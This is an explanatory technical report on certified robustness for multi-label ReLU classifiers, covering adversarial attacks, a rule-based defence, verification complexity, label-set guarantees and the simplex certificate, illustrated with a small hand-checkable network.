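# Certified robustness for multi-label ReLU classifiers

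## What a robustness certificate proves that an attack cannot

A multi-label classifier assigns a set of labels to an input. It might return person, car and dog for a photograph of a street, and no labels for a photograph of an empty beach. A multi-class classifier, the more familiar kind, always picks exactly one class from a list. Multi-label classifiers suit tasks in which several answers can be true together, such as finding diseases in a chest X-ray or topics in a document. Most of them are now neural networks, whose output can change when the input is altered in a way that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, and a procedure that searches for one an attack.

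Methods for certified robustness try to rule out adversarial examples by proof. A robustness certificate is a proof that a stated property of the output holds for every perturbation in a stated set, whatever attack produces the perturbation. For a multi-label classifier, the property might be that the whole label set stays the same, or only that the label "person" stays in the set.

### Scores, labels and perturbations

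The networks at issue are ReLU networks. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers (for a photograph, the pixel intensities), and it passes through $M$ layers. Each layer applies an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, and then replaces every negative entry with zero:

$$z^{(i)} = W^{(i)} a^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}, \qquad a^{(i)} = \max(0, z^{(i)}), \qquad a^{(0)} = x.$$

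The function $\max(0, z)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The last layer omits it and outputs $L$ scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_L(x)$, one for each label. A convolution is an affine map, so the description also fits many image networks.

A readout rule then turns the scores into labels. The threshold readout predicts every label whose score $f_i$ exceeds its threshold $t_i$. Many systems use a sigmoid to map each score to between 0 and 1 and predict the labels above 0.5, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0 on the raw score. The top-k readout predicts the $k$ labels with the highest scores, so $k = 1$ gives ordinary single-label prediction. Under either rule, the output depends only on the signs of differences called margins, which are $f_i - t_i$ for the threshold readout and $f_i - f_j$ for the top-k readout. For example, if "dog" has a score of 1.2 and a threshold of 0, its margin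 is 1.2, and a perturbation removes the label if it reduces the margin to zero or below.

A perturbation $\delta$ is a vector added to $x$, and a norm measures its size. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single entry, so an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 lets every pixel value change independently by up to 0.05. A radius means little unless its norm is stated, because the same perturbation can have very different sizes in the two norms. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, and changing each by 0.05 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.05 and an $\ell_2$ norm of about 19.4.

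### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Write $Y(x)$ for the predicted label set. The true distance to failure at $x$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes it:

$$r^*(x) = \inf \{\, \|\delta\| : Y(x+\delta) \neq Y(x) \,\}.$$

A successful attack finds a specific perturbation $\delta$ that changes the label set, which anyone can check by running the network on $x + \delta$. This proves that $\|\delta\|$ is an upper bound on $r^*(x)$, the true distance to failure. A certificate at radius $R$ proves that no perturbation of size up to $R$ changes the label set, so the certified radius $R$ is a lower bound on $r^*(x)$.

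Suppose the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label set has size 0.10. An attack might find one of size 0.14, and a certificate might prove that none exists up to 0.06. These two results leave the sizes in between unresolved, though better attacks and better proofs can narrow the gap. An attack that fails at 0.08 gives no bound, because it cannot try every direction and the gradients it usually follows can lead it to a point where it stops making progress. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) therefore objects to the common practice of measuring a network's robustness by the distortions that attacks needed, since a security guarantee requires the lower bound.

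A certificate applies to only one input, so each new photograph needs its own proof. It covers only the perturbations in the stated set, so an $\ell_2$ certificate usually guarantees nothing about a rotated image. It also proves only that a prediction is stable, so a classifier that misses the dog in the clean photograph can be certified to keep missing it within a large radius.

### How much depends on the attack

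A multi-label classifier gives an attacker more possible targets than a single-label one. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) defines a targeted attack by two sets of labels: $A$, whose labels must flip, and $B$, whose labels must stay the same. The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that meets both conditions. A spammer, for instance, wants the filter to stop labeling an image "advertising" but keep labeling it "scenery", so that the image still reaches people who like landscapes.

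To test the idea, they retrained Inception v3, an image network, on the PASCAL VOC photograph collections, which have 20 labels, and counted a label as present if its score was above 0.5. In one experiment they drew 1,000 images that the network labelled perfectly. For each image they picked one present and one absent label at random, then ran six attacks to flip both without changing the other 18. Two of the attacks, FGS and FG, take a single step along the gradient. ML-CW takes many small steps to minimise the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for every label still on the wrong side of its threshold. ML-DP replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point, solves for the smallest step that puts every label on the required side of its threshold, and repeats. Rank I and Rank II target the order of the label scores. The results on VOC 2007 were as follows, with distortion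 measured as the root mean square change on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | Distortion | Chosen labels that did not flip | Other labels disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGS | 5.9 | 90% | 0.6% |
| FG | 5.9 | 91% | 1.8% |
| ML-DP | 11.1 | 71% | 0.8% |
| Rank I | 3.2 | 19% | 4.2% |
| ML-CW | 2.4 | 5% | 0.4% |
| Rank II | 5.2 | 0% | 0.6% |

All six rows describe the same network. A tester who used only FGS would have reported that attacks on the chosen labels fail nine times in ten, but ML-CW flipped 95% of those labels with less than half the distortion. Song and colleagues tried to remove "person" from 100 images that also carried other labels. ML-CW succeeded on 93, and Rank II succeeded on all 100 without changing any of the other 19 labels. ML-CW also added "sheep" to 92 of 100 images that had no sheep.

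Later attacks have other goals. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) tries to make as many labels as possible appear at once, and again finds iterative attacks much more effective than one-step attacks. Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *TkML-AP*, attack the top-k readout, which doesn't use thresholds. To force a chosen set of $k$ labels into the output, the attacker must raise the lowest score inside the set above the highest score outside it.

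In *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, Yang, Han and Zhang (2021) ask how many labels an attacker can flip when free to choose which. For example, makers of stalkerware, phone software for spying on a partner, want to shed labels such as "records calls" but are happy to keep "tracks location" because it looks like parental control. Finding the worst combination within an $\ell_2$ budget is NP-hard, so they build the set greedily. The procedure starts with no labels, runs an attack for each candidate to measure how much extra perturbation it needs, adds one of the labels that need the least, and stops when the budget runs out. Reaching five labels out of 20 takes 94 attacks, so they instead use a quick estimate of the extra perturbation, dividing the size of the label's margin by the length of its gradient. An attack that flips five labels shows that at least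 five can be flipped, but only a certificate can give an upper bound on the number. This is the reverse of the bounds on distance, where an attack gives the upper bound and a certificate gives the lower one.

A weak attack can make a vulnerable model look safe. *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2025) shows this for universal perturbations, which are computed in advance and added to many different images. Its experiments on OpenImages used 100 labels and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The obvious way to attack several labels is to learn a perturbation for each and add them up. This worked on 97.6% of images for one label, 29.6% for two, 0.4% for five and none for ten. The paper's own method learns the single-label perturbations so that each keeps working when combined with others. Against the same model, it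 succeeded on 94.8% of images for ten labels and 95.2% for 20. At 20 labels, it changed 1.67% of the labels it was supposed to leave alone.

### A defence and the attack that got past it

Defences have the same problem as tests. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence specific to multi-label classifiers, based on rules that relate the labels, such as every cat is an animal, every motorbike is a vehicle, and no vehicle is an animal. If an attacker changes the predicted label "motorbike" to "cat" and leaves the other labels unchanged, the output describes a cat that is a vehicle and not an animal, and a system that checks the rules can reject the input.

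The defence turns each rule into a penalty. With outputs between 0 and 1, "cat implies animal" becomes $f_{\text{cat}}(1 - f_{\text{animal}})$. Outputs of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for animal give a penalty of 0.81, whereas 0.9 for both gives 0.09. The system rejects any input whose weighted sum of penalties over all rules exceeds a cut-off. Melacci and colleagues set the cut-off to reject about 10% of ordinary validation images. Training uses the same penalties but no adversarial examples. The method detected adversarial examples effectively when the attackers did not know the rules.

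They then wrote an attack for an opponent who knows the rules. Their basic attack takes the present label with the lowest score and the absent label with the highest, pushes both across their thresholds, and moves on to the next pair. The adaptive version adds the rule penalty to the quantity that the attacker minimises. This steers the search towards label sets that are wrong but coherent, such as a motorbike labelled "cat" and "animal" but not "vehicle", which pass the rejection test. The adaptive attack needs a larger perturbation.

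*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) counts this as a broken defence, typical of methods without a proof. That is a little harsh, since the defence did make attacks harder, and Melacci and colleagues leave open how easily a real attacker could work out the rules. Still, these experiments don't establish how large a perturbation the defended classifier withstands. The adaptive attack gave another upper bound on that size, and a stronger attack may give a smaller one. This has happened many times in single-label research, where Singla and Feizi report that new attacks break most defences, including networks that resist the attack used in their training but fall to a different one.

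### Two uses of the word "multi-label"

Papers on certified robustness use "multi-label" in two senses, so their certificates can cover different things. Singla and Feizi present certificates for a "multi-label classification problem", but they define a network with $K$ classes that predicts the one with the highest score, $\arg\max_i f_i(x)$. Their notation section switches between "multi-label" and "multi-class". Their certificates use the network's behaviour around one input to bound the radius within which that single predicted class stays the same. Jia and colleagues, like most of the literature, use "multi-label" for sets of labels, and they certify how many true labels stay in the set predicted by a noise-averaged classifier. The rest of this report uses "multi-label" only in this second sense.

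Results for classifiers that pick one winning class remain useful for multi-label classifiers. Class $k$ keeps winning as long as each of the $K - 1$ margins $f_k - f_j$ stays positive. A threshold readout keeps its label set as long as each of the $L$ margins $f_i - t_i$ keeps its sign. In both cases, a method that finds a safe radius for one margin can handle the margins one at a time, and the smallest radius holds for the whole prediction. If the proofs give 0.08 for the presence of "person", 0.03 for the presence of "car" and 0.11 for the absence of "dog", the certified radius of the full set is 0.03. A program that can only compare two classes can treat the threshold as a second class with a constant score.

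Reporting an unmodified single-class certificate for a multi-label network would be a mistake, because it proves only that the top-scoring label stays on top. It does not prove that any other predicted label is kept, or even that the top label stays above its threshold.

### Sound, complete and tight

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input, a set of perturbations and a property, and tries to decide whether the property holds for every perturbation in the set. It is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. An attack that declares the network safe whenever it finds no counterexample is an unsound verifier. A verifier must be sound for its certificates to count as proof, but soundness alone doesn't make it useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is also sound.

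Tightness is how close the certified radius comes to the true distance $r^*(x)$. In the earlier example, a certified radius of 0.06 against a true distance of 0.10 is sound and moderately tight. With a complete verifier, one can test a radius of 0.08, then 0.12 if the proof succeeds or 0.04 if it fails, and keep halving the step to approximate $r^*(x)$ as precisely as one likes. However, a complete verifier is only guaranteed to settle each test if given enough time.

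### Why exact answers are expensive

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given a ReLU network and a list of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, whether some input satisfies them all. Checking whether a label can fail under an $\ell_\infty$ limit fits this form, because the limit puts an upper and a lower bound on each input entry and the failure is one more linear inequality, $f_i \le t_i$. The theorem as stated does not cover an $\ell_2$ limit, because that constraint is quadratic. NP-complete means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that a method for solving every case quickly would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which decades of effort have produced none.

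The proof that exact verification is hard translates logical formulas into networks. For a clause such as "p or q or r", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - p - q - r)$ uses a single ReLU and equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. Additional units can restrict every input to 0 or 1. The sum of the clause outputs can then equal the number of clauses if and only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A fast exact verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of this kind, quickly.

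Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. A successful attack finds a violation, which is easy to check. A certificate proves that none exists, and no one knows a format for such proofs that is short for every network. The straightforward method splits on every ReLU, on or off, and solves a linear problem for each combination, which means $2^n$ cases for $n$ units in the worst case. Katz and colleagues verified prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLUs, or about $10^{90}$ combinations, but their solver still proved several properties because it could leave most of the units unsplit. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

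Even approximating the true radius, say to within a factor of two, is hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum adversarial distortion of a ReLU network with $n$ neurons to within a factor of $0.99 \ln n$. For 10,000 neurons that factor is about nine. The theorem applies to distortion measured in the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all entries.

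Unless P = NP, any certificate for that norm that is fast on every network must therefore be loose by more than this factor on some networks. The theorem concerns the worst networks, which may be very different from trained image classifiers, and it does not establish how loose a fast bound is on any particular network.

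## Stating the guarantee for a set of labels

A claim such as "the labels stay right" must be written as inequalities between numbers that the network computes before a verifier can prove it, and the same claim can stand for several different sets of inequalities. A radiologist may care most that "pneumonia" never drops out of the output. The operator of an image filter may accept a lost label or two, as long as "suitable for children" never appears by mistake. A certificate for one of these guarantees can be useless for the other.

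### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, two ReLUs and three labels, A, B and C:

$$a_1 = \max(0, x_1), \qquad a_2 = \max(0, 4x_2),$$

$$f_A = a_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}a_2 - 1, \qquad f_B = \tfrac{1}{2}a_2 - a_1 - 0.5, \qquad f_C = a_1 + 1.$$

All three thresholds are 0, and the input is $(2, 1)$. At this input, $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 4$, so the scores are 2, −0.5 and 3, and the threshold readout predicts A and C.

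Moving the input to $(1.88, 1.24)$, an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.27, changes the scores to 2.12, 0.10 and 2.88. Label B's score is now above its threshold, so the predicted set grows from {A, C} to {A, B, C}, but C still has the top score.

The nearest point where C loses first place is at distance 1.0 from the input. There, $x_2$ reaches 2 and C's lead over A, $f_C - f_A = 2 - \max(0, x_2)$, falls to zero. B catches up with C at a distance of about 1.24. A single-winner certificate at radius 0.9 would therefore be sound, even though the label set changes within a third of that radius.

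### Four claims about the labels

Let $s_i = 1$ if the network predicts label $i$ at the clean input and $s_i = -1$ if it does not. The signed margin

$$m_i(\delta) = s_i\,\big(f_i(x+\delta) - t_i\big)$$

is positive when label $i$ has the same status at $x + \delta$ as at $x$. Let $T$ be the set of true labels and $N$ a set of forbidden ones. Under the threshold readout, the four claims are as follows.

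| Claim | What must hold for every permitted perturbation | At (1.88, 1.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Label $i$ keeps its status | $m_i(\delta) > 0$ | Holds for A and C, fails for B |
| The whole set is unchanged | $m_i(\delta) > 0$ for every label | Fails |
| At least $e$ true labels remain | $f_i(x+\delta) > t_i$ for at least $e$ labels in $T$ | Holds for $e = 2$ if $T$ = {A, C} |
| No forbidden label appears | $f_i(x+\delta) \le t_i$ for every label in $N$ | Fails if B is forbidden |

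As with attacks, one point where a claim fails refutes it, but a point where it holds proves nothing about the others.

Each of the last two claims rules out only one kind of error. The claim about true labels would still hold if an attack made a threshold classifier output all 80 labels, and the claim about forbidden labels would still hold if an attack emptied the output. The claim about true labels is stronger under the top-$k$ readout, because the output always contains $k$ labels and a wrong label can enter only by replacing another.

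### From claims to margins

Most verifiers expect a single number that must stay positive. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a paper on speeding up such verifiers, describes the standard way to get one. Add a linear layer to the network, with a matrix that picks out the scores or score differences of interest and a bias that holds the thresholds. Then join the results, with a minimum for "and" and a maximum for "or". For the whole-set claim in the example, the matrix keeps the signs of A and C and flips that of B:

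$$g = \min\left(\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} f_A \\ f_B \\ f_C \end{bmatrix}\right) = \min(f_A,\, -f_B,\, f_C).$$

This gives 0.5 at $(2, 1)$ and −0.10 at $(1.88, 1.24)$. A verifier that proves $g > 0$ throughout a neighbourhood has certified the label set there.

The claim that at least $e$ true labels remain requires both a minimum and a maximum. For at least two of three true labels, with margins $u$, $v$ and $w$, the number to bound is $\max\{\min(u,v), \min(u,w), \min(v,w)\}$, which is the second largest margin.

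To show that a minimum stays positive, it is enough to show that each term does. A maximum can stay positive even if no single term does, because different terms can be positive at different perturbations. Suppose an attacker can remove the label "person" or the label "dog" from a photograph, but never both with the same perturbation. Neither label can be certified individually, but at least one always remains. Counting the individually certified labels therefore gives a sound value of $e$ that may be too low, and bounds on joint failures can raise it.

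The number of margins depends on the readout. With $L$ labels, the threshold readout needs $L$ margins, one per label. For the top-$k$ readout, Leino and Fredrikson, in *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021), prove that the set is unchanged exactly when every score inside it stays above every score outside it, ties aside. That makes $k(L-k)$ differences. The scores inside the set may change order freely. With 80 labels and $k = 3$, the counts are:

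| Readout | Margins to bound | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Each score minus its threshold | 80 |
| Top 3, set unchanged | Each of 3 scores minus each of 77 | 231 |
| Single winner | The top score minus each of the others | 79 |

*Prophecy* (2025), a tool that infers formal properties from neuron activations, handles the single-winner case with one solver query for each class other than the winner. In each query, the solver looks for a permitted input that gives that class a higher score than the winner. Any such input is a counterexample, and the proof is complete once the solver has shown that none exists for any of these classes.

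Upper and lower bounds on the 80 scores can replace the 231 differences if we check that the lowest possible score inside the set exceeds the highest possible score outside. This check is sound but often looser than necessary, because a change that raises two scores together cancels in their difference. In the example, perturbations of $\ell_2$ size up to 0.9 can lower the score of C to 2.1 and raise that of A to 3.27, so separate bounds can't show that C stays ahead. However, C's score minus A's is $2 - \max(0, x_2)$, which never falls below 0.1.

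Top-$k$ and threshold certificates also guarantee different things. Wu and Zhou (2016), in *A Unified View of Multi-Label Performance Measures*, define the label-wise margin as the smallest difference between the score of a true label and the score of any other label. If this margin is positive, the ranking is perfect, but a threshold classifier still makes mistakes unless its thresholds fall in the gap. Similarly, a perturbation that adds 1 to every score leaves every top-$k$ set unchanged but may push several labels over their thresholds.

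### The weakest label sets the radius

The rule that the smallest radius holds for the whole set is exact for true distances. With $r_i^*$ as the true distance to failure of label $i$ alone,

$$r^*(x) = \min_i r_i^*(x).$$

Adding a label to the list adds one more term to the minimum, so the radius can only shrink or stay the same. If each label independently had a 1% chance of a radius below 0.5, at least one label would fall short on about 18% of images with 20 labels and 55% of images with 80. Real labels are not independent, so the actual figures will differ.

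Most of the per-label radii in the minimum belong to labels absent from the image. MS-COCO, a standard photograph collection, has 80 labels and, as Jia and colleagues report, an average of 2.9 per image. On a typical image, any of about 77 absent labels can set the radius, including many whose false prediction would do no harm. In the three-label network, the prediction for the absent label B changes first. A list of per-label radii is more informative than their minimum and requires no extra computation when the verifier has already bounded each margin.

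Leino and Fredrikson point out that, for the top-$k$ readout, proving that each of the $k$ predicted labels stays is enough to prove that the whole set stays the same, because the output always has exactly $k$ labels. This is not enough for the threshold readout, which can add a label without dropping one. The move to $(1.88, 1.24)$ keeps both A and C but still changes the set.

### Stable predictions and correct ones

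Label preservation, the usual property in verification according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), does not depend on the true labels. To also guarantee correctness, the signs $s_i$ must come from the true labels instead of the prediction. A label that the network gets wrong at the clean input then has a negative margin there, so no radius can be certified for it.

Suppose the true labels in the example are A, B and C. Then the perturbation that adds B corrects a mistake, but the stability claim still fails at distance 0.27.

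A common measure for single-label classifiers is verified-robust accuracy, the fraction of test inputs on which the prediction is both correct and certified. Computing it requires the true labels, which are available for a test set but not for a deployed system's inputs. Leino and Fredrikson therefore insist that certification must not depend on the true label, and they criticise earlier work on top-$k$ predictions for counting a point as certified if its true label was guaranteed to stay among the top $k$.

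Their objection also applies to the claim that at least $e$ true labels remain, which Jia and colleagues certify for noise-averaged classifiers. The claim is fine as a test-set measure, but nobody can evaluate it for a new photograph because nobody knows the set of true labels $T$. The theorem behind it accepts any set of labels in place of $T$, so an operator could insert the predicted labels and obtain a guarantee that at least $e$ of those remain, but this would guarantee only stability.

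### Relaxed top-k guarantees

Image benchmarks often use top-$k$ accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if the true label is among the $k$ highest scores. A classifier that is right at $k = 1$ is also right at $k = 2$. Leino and Fredrikson show that robustness at $k = 1$, however, does not imply robustness at $k = 2$. If one label is far ahead and the next two are almost tied, a small change to the input can alter the top-2 set without changing the top label.

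The reverse happens in the three-label network, where A overtakes C at distance 1.0. The top-1 prediction changes there, but the top-2 set {A, C} stays the same until B overtakes A. The difference $f_A - f_B = 2\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2) - 0.5$ first reaches zero at distance 1.12.

Leino and Fredrikson propose a weaker property, relaxed top-$K$ robustness, where $K$ is a cap on the size of the set. A point has it at radius $\varepsilon$ if the top-$k$ set is stable for some $k$ from 1 to $K$. To certify it, they use a Lipschitz constant $\Lambda_{ji}$ for each pair of labels, a limit on how much $f_j - f_i$ can change per unit of distance. Writing $F^k$ for the set of the $k$ highest-scoring labels at the clean input, they compute

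$$m^k = \min_{j \in F^k,\; i \notin F^k} \big(f_j - f_i - \varepsilon \Lambda_{ji}\big), \qquad m = \max_{k \le K} m^k,$$

and certify the point if $m > 0$. Otherwise the network returns an extra answer that means "rejected".

Take $\varepsilon = 1.05$ and $K = 2$ in the example:

- For $k = 1$, the lead of C over A is 1 and can shrink by at most 1 per unit of distance, which leaves −0.05. The lead of C over B is 3.5 with a constant of about 2.83, which leaves 0.53. So $m^1 = -0.05$.
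- For $k = 2$, only B is outside. The lead of A over B is 2.5 with a constant of about 2.24, which leaves 0.15, and the lead of C over B again leaves 0.53. So $m^2 = 0.15$.

The maximum is 0.15, so the point passes with the set {A, C}, although the winner alone would have failed.

Read literally, the definition allows a different $k$ for each perturbation, whereas the theorem in the paper proves that one $k$ works for all of them. The example at radius 1.2 satisfies the literal definition but not the fixed-$k$ version. Some perturbations of that size put A above C and others put B above A, but each leaves either the top-1 set or the top-2 set intact. The fixed-$k$ version is the useful one because it guarantees a single set that a user can rely on.

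In experiments at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.141, the relaxation made a large difference on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten land-use classes. Each image has one official label, but an image labelled "highway" may also show crops or a river. The standard certified network rejected 20.4% of test images and was both certified and correct on 74.9%. With $K = 3$, rejections fell to 7.3% and the corresponding certified accuracy rose to 90.8%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, certified accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.0% with $K = 5$.

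Only part of this gain comes from an easier test, which requires just that the true label be in a certified set of up to $K$ labels. About 80% of the certified points still had a top-1 guarantee, and on CIFAR-100 the relaxed network gave top-1 guarantees to 5% of the points that the standard one had rejected. These networks use MinMax activations instead of ReLUs, so the figures don't transfer directly to ReLU networks.

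A relaxed guarantee that holds for "some $k$" can be too weak for a multi-label classifier, because with $k = 1$ it is only a single-winner certificate. A report that uses this guarantee should give the value of $k$ for each input.

The same paper also offers affinity robustness, which excludes particular mistakes by requiring the stable top-$k$ set to fit inside one of several groups of labels chosen in advance. An attacker can then at most exchange labels within a group. Leino and Fredrikson tried this on the aircraft collision-avoidance task that Katz and colleagues had studied, where the network chooses between five advisories from "hard left" to "hard right". Only neighbouring advisories may share a group, which forbids a jump from "left" to "right".

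At an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.01, the network rejected 19.5% of the points and certified the others in a single forward pass. An earlier search-based method took an average of 7.6 hours per certified point and timed out after 12 hours on 16% of points. The comparison is approximate because the earlier method searched for the limiting radius at each point, while the newer one tested a fixed radius on a network trained for the purpose.

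### Certified precision, recall and F1

When whole-set certificates are rare, a count of guaranteed labels is more useful. Precision is the share of predicted labels that are true, recall is the share of true labels that the network predicts, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Certified precision, recall and F1 replace each count with its worst case.

Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, do this for adversarial patches, small regions of an image in which the attacker may set the pixels at will. They treat each label as its own yes-or-no problem and try to prove that the answer matches the true value for every patch. A true label with a proof adds one to $TP_{\text{low}}$, the guaranteed number of true positives. A true label without a proof adds one to $FN_{\text{up}}$, the largest possible number of missed labels, and an absent label without a proof adds one to $FP_{\text{up}}$,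 the largest possible number of wrongly added ones. Then

$$\text{precision} \ge \frac{TP_{\text{low}}}{TP_{\text{low}} + FP_{\text{up}}}, \qquad \text{recall} \ge \frac{TP_{\text{low}}}{TP_{\text{low}} + FN_{\text{up}}}, \qquad F_1 \ge \frac{2\,TP_{\text{low}}}{2\,TP_{\text{low}} + FP_{\text{up}} + FN_{\text{up}}}.$$

The bound on F1 follows from the other two.

Suppose an image has four true labels out of ten, and the proofs succeed for three of the four true labels and four of the six absent ones. The attacker can then cause at most one miss and two additions. Certified precision is 3/5 (60%), certified recall is 3/4 (75%), and certified F1 is 6/9 (about 67%). The actual worst case may be milder, because there may be no single perturbation that causes all three errors.

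For a top-$k$ readout, Jia and colleagues derive the same measures from $e$, the number of true labels guaranteed to remain. Certified precision is $e/k$, certified recall is $e/|T|$ and certified F1 is $2e/(|T|+k)$. With $e = 3$, $k = 5$ and $|T| = 4$, the results are again 60%, 75% and 67%.

The choice of $k$ limits precision. The default for MS-COCO is $k = 10$, and with 2.9 true labels per image, the average precision cannot exceed about 29%, even with no attack and a perfect ranking. A low certified precision in this setting may therefore have little to do with robustness.

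Hamming loss, the fraction of labels that the classifier gets wrong, has the opposite weakness. In the ten-label case, its certified upper bound is 3/10. On MS-COCO, however, a network that never predicts any label would have a Hamming loss of only 3.6%, guaranteed at every radius, although its recall of zero would show that it detects nothing.

Precision and recall also have to be read together, because moving the prediction threshold trades one against the other. On MS-COCO, with patches of about 2% of the image area, Jacob and colleagues certified each label separately and obtained 51% certified precision at 50% certified recall, and 23% at 75%. On clean images, the same defended classifier had 99% precision at 50% recall, and 88% at 75%.

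Two papers can also average the same guarantees differently. Jia and colleagues compute each measure per image and take the mean, whereas Jacob and colleagues add up the counts over all images before computing the measure. Suppose one image has four true labels, three of them guaranteed, and another has one true label, which isn't guaranteed. The mean certified recall is 37.5%, but the pooled recall is 3/5, or 60%.

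## A radius from one forward pass

Every guarantee for a label set requires certain margins to keep their sign. For an affine classifier, one division gives the radius within which a label's margin keeps its sign. Suppose label $i$ has score $w \cdot x + b$ and threshold $t$. The score equals the threshold on the label's decision plane, which lies at $\ell_2$ distance $|w \cdot x + b - t| / \|w\|_2$ from $x$. A perturbation smaller than this distance cannot add or remove the label.

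Around almost every input, there is a region in which a ReLU network behaves exactly like an affine classifier. Singla and Feizi build their simplex certificate on this fact. The certificate takes very little computation, but its main weakness is that the region is often tiny.

### The affine map around an input

Run the network on the input $u$ and record which ReLU units are on. This record is the activation pattern $\theta$, with $\theta_j^{(i)} = 1$ if unit $j$ of layer $i$ receives a value of at least zero and $\theta_j^{(i)} = 0$ otherwise. A unit that is on passes its value through unchanged, and a unit that is off outputs zero. As long as the pattern stays the same, a ReLU layer therefore does nothing more than multiply by a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, and the whole network collapses into a single affine map. With one hidden layer, the map is

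$$f(x) = W^{(2)}\,\mathrm{diag}(\theta)\,\big(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}\big) + b^{(2)} = W^{\theta}x + b^{\theta}.$$

The activation region is the set of all inputs that share the pattern. Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, which keeps the unit's incoming value on the same side of zero. This also holds in deeper layers, because a deep unit's incoming value is an affine function of $x$ as long as all earlier units keep their states. The region is therefore a convex polyhedron with at most one face per hidden unit.

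Singla and Feizi compute the region and the map together. Their algorithm carries a matrix $C$ and a vector $d$ such that $Cx + d$ gives the values entering the current layer, starting from $C = W^{(1)}$ and $d = b^{(1)}$. At each hidden layer it does the following:

1. Compute the layer's values at $u$ and note which units are on.
2. Store the rows of $C$ and the entries of $d$ as faces of the region, with their signs flipped for units that are off, so that every stored inequality reads $P_n x + q_n \ge 0$.
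3. Set the rows of $C$ and the entries of $d$ to zero for units that are off, multiply both by the next layer's weights, and add the next layer's bias to $d$.

After the last layer, $C$ and $d$ are $W^\theta$ and $b^\theta$.

This single forward pass takes more computation than an ordinary one because it multiplies each weight matrix by a matrix with a column for every input entry, rather than by a vector. There are 784 columns for an image from MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits, and 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. For the photograph, the matrix for a single layer of 1,000 units has about 150 million entries. Standard software can instead compute each row as a gradient, but it needs a separate call for every unit. Singla and Feizi leave convolutional networks to future work.

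### The nearest plane and the nearest face

Inside the region, the score of label $i$ equals its threshold on a known plane. The distance from $u$ to that plane is

$$d_i = \frac{|f_i(u) - t_i|}{\|W_i^{\theta}\|_2},$$

where the row $W_i^\theta$ is the gradient of the score. The distance to the nearest face of the region is

$$P_{\min} = \min_n \frac{|P_n u + q_n|}{\|P_n\|_2}.$$

The simplex certificate for label $i$ is $\min(d_i, P_{\min})$. It is sound because the closest point to $u$ at which the label fails is at least this far away. If that point lies inside the region, it lies on the decision plane, so its distance from $u$ is at least $d_i$. If it lies outside, the straight line from $u$ to it must cross a face, so its distance is at least $P_{\min}$.

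Singla and Feizi's original formula is for a single winning class $k$ and uses the score difference $f_k - f_j$ and the row difference $W_k^\theta - W_j^\theta$ for every other class $j$. With a threshold readout, calculating each label's radius takes only that label's row and threshold, and the smallest radius again holds for the whole set.

In the three-label network, both hidden units are on at $(2, 1)$, so the affine map is

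$$f_A = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad f_B = -x_1 + 2x_2 - 0.5, \qquad f_C = x_1 + 1.$$

The region's faces are $x_1 = 0$, at distance 2, and $x_2 = 0$, at distance 1.

| Label | Size of margin | Length of gradient | Distance to plane | Distance to nearest face | Simplex certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.236 | 0.224 | 1 | 0.224 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 |

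The certified radius of the whole set is 0.224, whereas the unmodified single-winner formula gives 1.00 because it only protects C's lead.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gave the same bound for every $\ell_p$ norm a few months before Singla and Feizi. For a limit in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the only change is to divide by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of its length, so the radius for B is $0.5 / 3 \approx 0.167$. Croce and colleagues also required pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, which rules out some perturbations that the plain formula allows and raised their bounds by 20% on average.

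### When the certificate is exact

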